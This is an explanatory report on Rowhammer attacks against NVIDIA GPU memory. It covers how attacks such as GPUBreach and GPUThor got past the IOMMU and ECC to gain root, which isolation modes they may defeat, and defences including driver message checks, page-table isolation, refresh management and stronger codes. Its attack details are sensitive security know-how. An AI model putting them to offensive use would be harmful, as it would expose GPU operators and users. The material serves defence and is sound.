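AMD says in its 3 December 2025 security bulletin on GPUHammer (AMD-SB-7049) that its ECC feature for GDDR6 will help protect against Rowhammer, because the hardware will either repair a corrupted value or report it. The bulletin lists the product families that support GDDR6, including the Radeon RX 5000 to RX 9000 series and the Radeon PRO W5000 to W7000 series.

The bulletin doesn't report bit flips on any AMD card, so its list shows which products use the same type of memory, not which are vulnerable. The list doesn't seem fully reliable even for that, since it includes the Radeon VII and RX Vega cards, which use HBM2. It also doesn't show which cards let the owner turn ECC on.

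AMD's bulletin came before GPUThor bypassed ECC on an NVIDIA card, so the bulletin isn't evidence that ECC on an AMD card will catch every bit flip. GPUThor's result doesn't transfer directly to AMD cards, which may use a different error-correcting code. The bulletin also doesn't mention the IOMMU, which no published attack had yet shown to be relevant to GPUs.

GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach and GPUThor all targeted NVIDIA cards. Their papers contain no results for discrete graphics cards from AMD or Intel, or for other accelerators such as Google's TPUs. The lack of results is not evidence that those products are safer. However, the researchers had to work out undocumented details of NVIDIA's memory layout and page tables, and an attacker would have to repeat much of that work for another vendor.

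Hu and colleagues cite an older attack, *Grand Pwning Unit* (2018), that used a mobile device's integrated GPU to flip bits in LPDDR3 memory. An integrated GPU normally uses the host's own memory, so turning on ECC for a separate graphics card would not protect that memory.

### Partitioned GPUs, virtual GPUs and confidential computing

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card into hardware partitions for different users. Rowhammer can flip bits only in data stored in the same memory bank as the attacker's. MIG gives each partition its own memory channels, so two users' data never share a bank. In the GPUHammer paper, Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that MIG prevents one user from directly flipping bits in another's data.

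This argument doesn't cover the later attacks, in which attackers corrupt their own page tables. If a MIG partition keeps its users' page tables in its own memory, an attacker might still corrupt one. The outcome would depend on whether the hardware blocks a page-table entry that points outside the partition, and none of the attack papers tests this. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier work on attacks between MIG partitions, so the separation isn't perfect.

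Lin and colleagues left MIG and virtual GPUs out of the GPUBreach paper because operators mainly use them on server cards with HBM, where nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer. The lack of a demonstration is a good reason to expect little immediate danger, but it doesn't show that partitions would contain an attack once someone finds bit flips on those cards.

A virtual GPU lets a virtual machine use a share of a physical card. Some of these setups turn off Unified Virtual Memory, which GPUBreach needs. However, GDDRHammer corrupted page tables without that feature, so turning it off might stop GPUBreach but not GDDRHammer. An operator who rents out virtual GPUs on a card with known bit flips, such as the A6000, can't rely on this setting as a defence.

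Confidential computing assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single protected virtual machine. No other customer has data on those GPUs, so the GPUHammer paper concludes that confidential computing, like MIG, stops customers from tampering with each other's data. But an untrusted program inside the virtual machine could still try to attack other programs there or the machine's kernel. GPUBreach lists the effect of its attack under confidential computing as unknown.

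## Measures that cover what the IOMMU and ECC leave open

Researchers have gained root on an RTX A6000 with both the IOMMU and ECC enabled, so owners of similar cards need further protection. Every remaining gap has at least one known remedy. Owners can apply only the last two remedies in the table themselves, and the rest depend on NVIDIA or the memory makers.

| Gap | Measure | Where it exists |
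|---|---|---|
| The driver uses GPU messages unchecked | Copy each message and check it first | Partly in Nova, the separate Linux driver |
| A bit flip can redirect a page-table entry | Keep page tables away from users' data | Research on CPU memory |
| The GPU uses corrupted entries | Attach a cryptographic check to each entry | Research on CPU memory |
| Repeated activations flip bits | Refresh management, per-row counting | Memory standards and some products |
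| Several flips in one block get past ECC | Stronger codes | CPU memory in servers |
| Nobody notices the search for flips | Watch error counts, resets and row replacements | Available now, if ECC is on |
| Untrusted programs can use the GPU | Limit what runs on it | Available now |

### Checking what the GPU writes

GPUBreach got past the IOMMU because NVIDIA's driver acted on unchecked values in host memory that it shares with the GPU. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything from the GPU as untrusted, copy it to a separate buffer and check it before use. The order of the steps matters:

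1. The driver reads the message's length once and keeps it in memory that the GPU cannot reach.
2. It compares that length with the size of the receiving buffer and discards the message if it is too long.
3. It copies the message.
4. It checks the other values in the copy, such as list indexes and loop counts.
5. It uses only the copy from then on.

Copying alone would not have stopped GPUBreach, because the overflow happened during the copying. Checking a value in shared memory is not enough either, since a hijacked GPU can change the value after it is checked but before it is used.

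The extra work should cause little slowdown, because these messages are short and the driver doesn't need to inspect bulk data, such as a model's results, that it only passes on. Finding every unchecked value is the harder part. The buffer for page faults alone has more than a dozen fields that the released driver reads without checking their range.

Range checks catch impossible values, but they don't catch false values within the allowed range. A hijacked GPU could still report that a task has finished when it hasn't, which might make a result wrong but shouldn't let the attacker write to kernel memory.

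### Keeping page tables away from user data

Rowhammer affects only nearby rows, so a program can't easily corrupt a page table that isn't stored close to the program's own data. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver reserve a separate part of GPU memory for page tables. NVIDIA's driver already groups page tables in 2 MB regions, but it can take those regions from the same pool as users' data.

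The reserve wouldn't need much space. A 48 GB card has about 12.6 million pages of 4 KB. Mapping each page once, at 8 bytes per entry, takes 96 MB, or 0.2% of the memory. With 2 MB pages it takes less than 400 KB. But programs can also map host memory, or map one page several times, so the reserve could run out. The driver would then have to refuse new mappings, because borrowing ordinary memory would bring the problem back.

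The driver would also have to leave some rows empty at the edge of the reserve. Rows with consecutive addresses aren't always next to each other inside the chip, so choosing which rows to leave empty requires knowing the physical layout of each type of memory.

Even then, a program could in theory make the GPU look up translations so often that the lookups hammer the memory rows that hold the page tables. Researchers have done this on CPUs, but Lin and colleagues expect it to be harder on GPUs because GPU memory takes longer to respond. They also name several isolation designs for CPU memory that could work on GPUs if NVIDIA's driver supported them. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have announced such support.

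Lin and colleagues also considered limiting the use of small pages. This would increase the memory GPUBreach needs by 16 to 256 times, more than most cards have, but it could make some accesses to data shared between CPU and GPU up to 256 times slower. That slowdown now looks hard to justify. GDDRHammer corrupted entries for 2 MB pages, as did GPUThor's attack with ECC enabled, so the restriction probably wouldn't stop either attack.

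### Cryptographic checks on page-table entries

A message authentication code is a short value that hardware computes from data and a secret key. The hardware could store one when the driver writes a page-table entry, then recompute it when the GPU reads the entry. If a bit has flipped, the two values almost certainly differ.

The main advantage over SECDED is that the number of flipped bits doesn't matter. With a 32-bit code, a corrupted entry has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. An attacker who could try once a second would need about 136 years on average to succeed.

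The GPUBreach paper, by Lin and colleagues, says such a check can fully stop its exploit. The check should also stop GDDRHammer and GeForge, since both begin with a bit flip in a page-table or directory entry.

Three research designs for CPU memory take this approach:

| Design | Where it stores the code | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| PT-Guard | Unused bits of page-table entries | Page tables |
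| SafeGuard | Space that ECC memory has for check bits | All data |
| CSI:Rowhammer | Space that ECC memory has for check bits | All data |

A GPU version of SafeGuard or CSI:Rowhammer would also detect flips in model weights and program code, which PT-Guard would miss. PT-Guard would need enough unused bits in NVIDIA's page-table entries. The entries for 2 MB pages may have room, since they are 128 bits long and the frame number takes up only 25 bits.

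On a GPU, the hardware would have to finish the check before using the entry. If the check took as long as the 10 milliseconds that the A6000 takes to act on an ECC error, an attacker could still use the corrupted entry. Even if the check finished in time, an attacker could crash programs by making it fail.

GPUThor (Lin et al.) notes that nobody has yet studied how much such hardware defences would slow GPUs or how much storage they would need.

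### Refresh management and per-row counting

Refresh management is meant to prevent the flips themselves. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two thresholds for the number of activations in a bank. At the first, the memory controller can send a command that gives the chip extra time to refresh rows at risk. At the second, the bank blocks further accesses until the count comes down.

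Target Row Refresh has to fit its work into the regular refreshes, whereas refresh management gives the memory chip extra time for this work when a bank is unusually busy. But refresh management counts activations across the whole bank, so the chip still has to identify which rows need refreshing. An attacker who can make it pick the wrong rows may still cause bit flips.

The Next Web describes refresh management as a feature of future GPU memory, but the GDDR6 and HBM3 standards already include it. A card benefits only if its memory controller uses the feature, and researchers have found that none of the DDR5 CPUs they examined do. The many bit flips on the A6000 suggest that this card doesn't use it either, or sets the thresholds too high.

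Some other cards seem to use refresh management. Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured delays that they attribute to it on RTX 4060, RTX 3080 and RTX 3070 Ti cards. None of the GPU Rowhammer papers reports bit flips on these models, but the only one of the three tested in those papers was the RTX 3080, in a laptop version.

Refresh management creates a security risk on shared cards, because different users' data can be in the same bank. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the delays it causes to identify which application another user was running, scoring up to 95% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. They also forced banks to block, which slowed other programs by a factor of 4.8 on average. Most operators should still use refresh management, because an attacker who gains root can keep their access, whereas a slowdown ends when the attacker's program stops.

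#### Counting each row

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) gives every row its own counter, so the chip does not have to guess which rows are being accessed heavily, and an attacker cannot hide those rows by accessing many others. When a row's count reaches a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which must pause while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows.

Suppose PRAC makes the chip refresh a row's neighbours after every 1,000 activations of that row. The most easily flipped cells on the four cards in the GPUThor experiments needed at least 12,300 activations, so each refresh would come long before a bit could flip. According to CyberInsider, the attack activates a row about 110,000 times between regular refreshes. PRAC would refresh the neighbours about 110 times in that period.

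The counters slow memory down because the chip has to update one at every activation. *PRACtical* (2025) gives the delay as about 5 nanoseconds per row cycle. Adding this to the A6000's 45-nanosecond row cycle would reduce a bank's maximum activation rate by 10%. Programs that read a lot of data from each open row would slow down less.

*DREAM* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2025) describes directed refresh management, in which the memory controller tracks the rows and signals to the chip which one has neighbours that need refreshing. A GPU maker could then design its own tracker instead of relying on the memory maker's undocumented one. Each command covers one row in each of 8 or 32 banks, so it can occupy many banks even when only one is under attack.

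#### GDDR7 and HBM

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) to DDR5 in April 2024 (JEDEC, 2024). DDR5 is CPU memory, so this change doesn't protect a graphics card.

For GDDR7, JEDEC highlights on-die ECC with real-time reporting, a way to mark data known to be bad, and scrubbing, in which the chip reads through its memory and repairs errors. Its list of data-integrity features doesn't include refresh management or PRAC, although the full standard may contain more. Reporting could show owners the corrected errors that on-die ECC often hides. Scrubbing is less useful against Rowhammer, because an attacker can flip several bits in a block within milliseconds, before the chip scrubs it.

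HBM3 has refresh management, and the 2025 HBM4 standard adds directed refresh management. Neither standard guarantees that a particular accelerator uses these features well, so buyers should ask the vendor.

### Stronger error correction

In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues suggest Chipkill as a stronger form of ECC. Chipkill spreads each block of data over several memory chips, with enough check data to rebuild the block if one chip fails completely. Servers have used it since the 1990s.

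Chipkill suits GDDR6 cards badly. Each chip has its own connection to the GPU, and the controller normally reads a 32-byte block from one chip. With chipkill, it would have to involve several chips in each read, which uses up bandwidth.

Chipkill is also designed for errors that come from one faulty chip in a block, whereas Rowhammer can flip bits in several chips. The Intel code that Kamadan and colleagues defeated in ECC.fail was also designed to repair chip faults, so replacing SECDED with a Chipkill code does not automatically make memory safer against Rowhammer.

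Another option is a code, such as Reed–Solomon, that can repair a few wrong bytes anywhere in a block. A Reed–Solomon code with *r* check bytes has a minimum distance of *r* + 1. The table applies this rule to 32-byte blocks on a 48 GB card. Its figures are calculated, not taken from a published GPU design.

| Check bytes per block | Memory used | Wrong bytes always repaired | Wrong bytes always detected |
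|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the A6000's current amount) | 3 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 GB | Up to 1 | Up to 2 |
| 5 | 7.5 GB | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |

With five check bytes, an attacker would need to flip bits in at least four different bytes of the same block to corrupt data silently. If GPUThor's flips on the RTX A5000 fell at random, a bank would contain on average about 0.5 blocks with three flips but only 0.0014 with four. That is about one four-flip block per 700 banks, and the card has 384 banks.

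Repairing double flips would also remove most of the errors behind the 10-millisecond attack, which better detection alone would not do. It would use another 4.5 GB of memory and require more reads. On the A6000, one 32-byte read of check data covers 16 blocks. With five check bytes per block, it would cover only six, so ECC would probably slow programs by more than the current 3–10%.

### NVIDIA's August 2026 notice

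NVIDIA published security notice 5873 on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. OSG summarizes its advice:

- Turn on system-level ECC on every GPU that supports it.
- Turn on the host's IOMMU and verify that it isolates DMA.
- Use data-center products where security matters most.
- Monitor corrected and uncorrectable errors, unexpected resets and row replacements.
- Review who shares each GPU and how well their work is isolated.

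This advice doesn't resolve the conflict with NVIDIA's own instructions for multi-GPU servers, which call for passthrough mode.

OSG also notes that GPUThor has no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known security flaw. A scanner that looks only for CVE numbers won't flag an exposed card, so operators have to check card models and settings themselves. OSG advises starting with shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines where users can run any GPU program.

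### What monitoring can miss

Monitoring works best during the days-long search for usable flips, because the takeover itself is too quick for an operator to stop.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rising count of corrected errors | The search for weak bits | Later errors, once the count stalls |
| Uncorrectable errors and row replacements | Double flips | Silent corruption |
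| Unexpected resets | Uncorrectable errors, or tampering with driver messages | Attacks that leave the card running |

Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's corrected-error count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. With ECC off, GPUThor's best test produced about 1,500 bit flips an hour on this card. If ECC corrected most of them, the count could stall within a few hours. A daily check might then show a high but steady count, which could make an active attack look like an old fault.

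Operators should therefore read the count every few minutes, store the results on another machine and investigate the first sharp rise. They should treat a stalled count as missing information, not as a sign that the errors have stopped.

Silent corruption is harder to catch because it doesn't trigger a row replacement. At most, it raises the count of corrected errors by one, which looks harmless.

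Hiding the count of corrected errors from ordinary users would make the search only slightly harder. Lin and colleagues found that attackers can also detect corrections from small changes in their own programs' running time.

### Untrusted code on a single-user machine

The Hacker News reports that the GPUThor researchers advise against sharing a GPU between tenants and recommend restricting untrusted CUDA programs. Not sharing a GPU protects each customer's data from other customers, but it does not help on a single-user machine, where the user started the hostile program.

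The Next Web gives three examples of how such code could arrive: a downloaded model, a package that a training script installs, and an AI agent working in a sandbox. A model file that contains only weights is data and can't start a GPU program itself, but some model formats can run code when a user opens them, and some models come with their own scripts.

The simplest protection is to deny GPU access to programs that don't need it. On Linux, NVIDIA's driver normally lets every local account use the GPU. An administrator can limit access to certain accounts and run untrusted code under an account without access, or run it in a sandbox that can't reach the GPU.

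An ordinary container offers little protection against these attacks when untrusted code needs the GPU, because the code still uses the real card and the host's own driver, both of which GPUBreach attacked.

A virtual machine with the whole card assigned to it is a better choice because it should contain an attack on the driver, as long as the IOMMU confines the card to that machine's memory. The user should keep passwords and private files out of the virtual machine and delete it afterwards.
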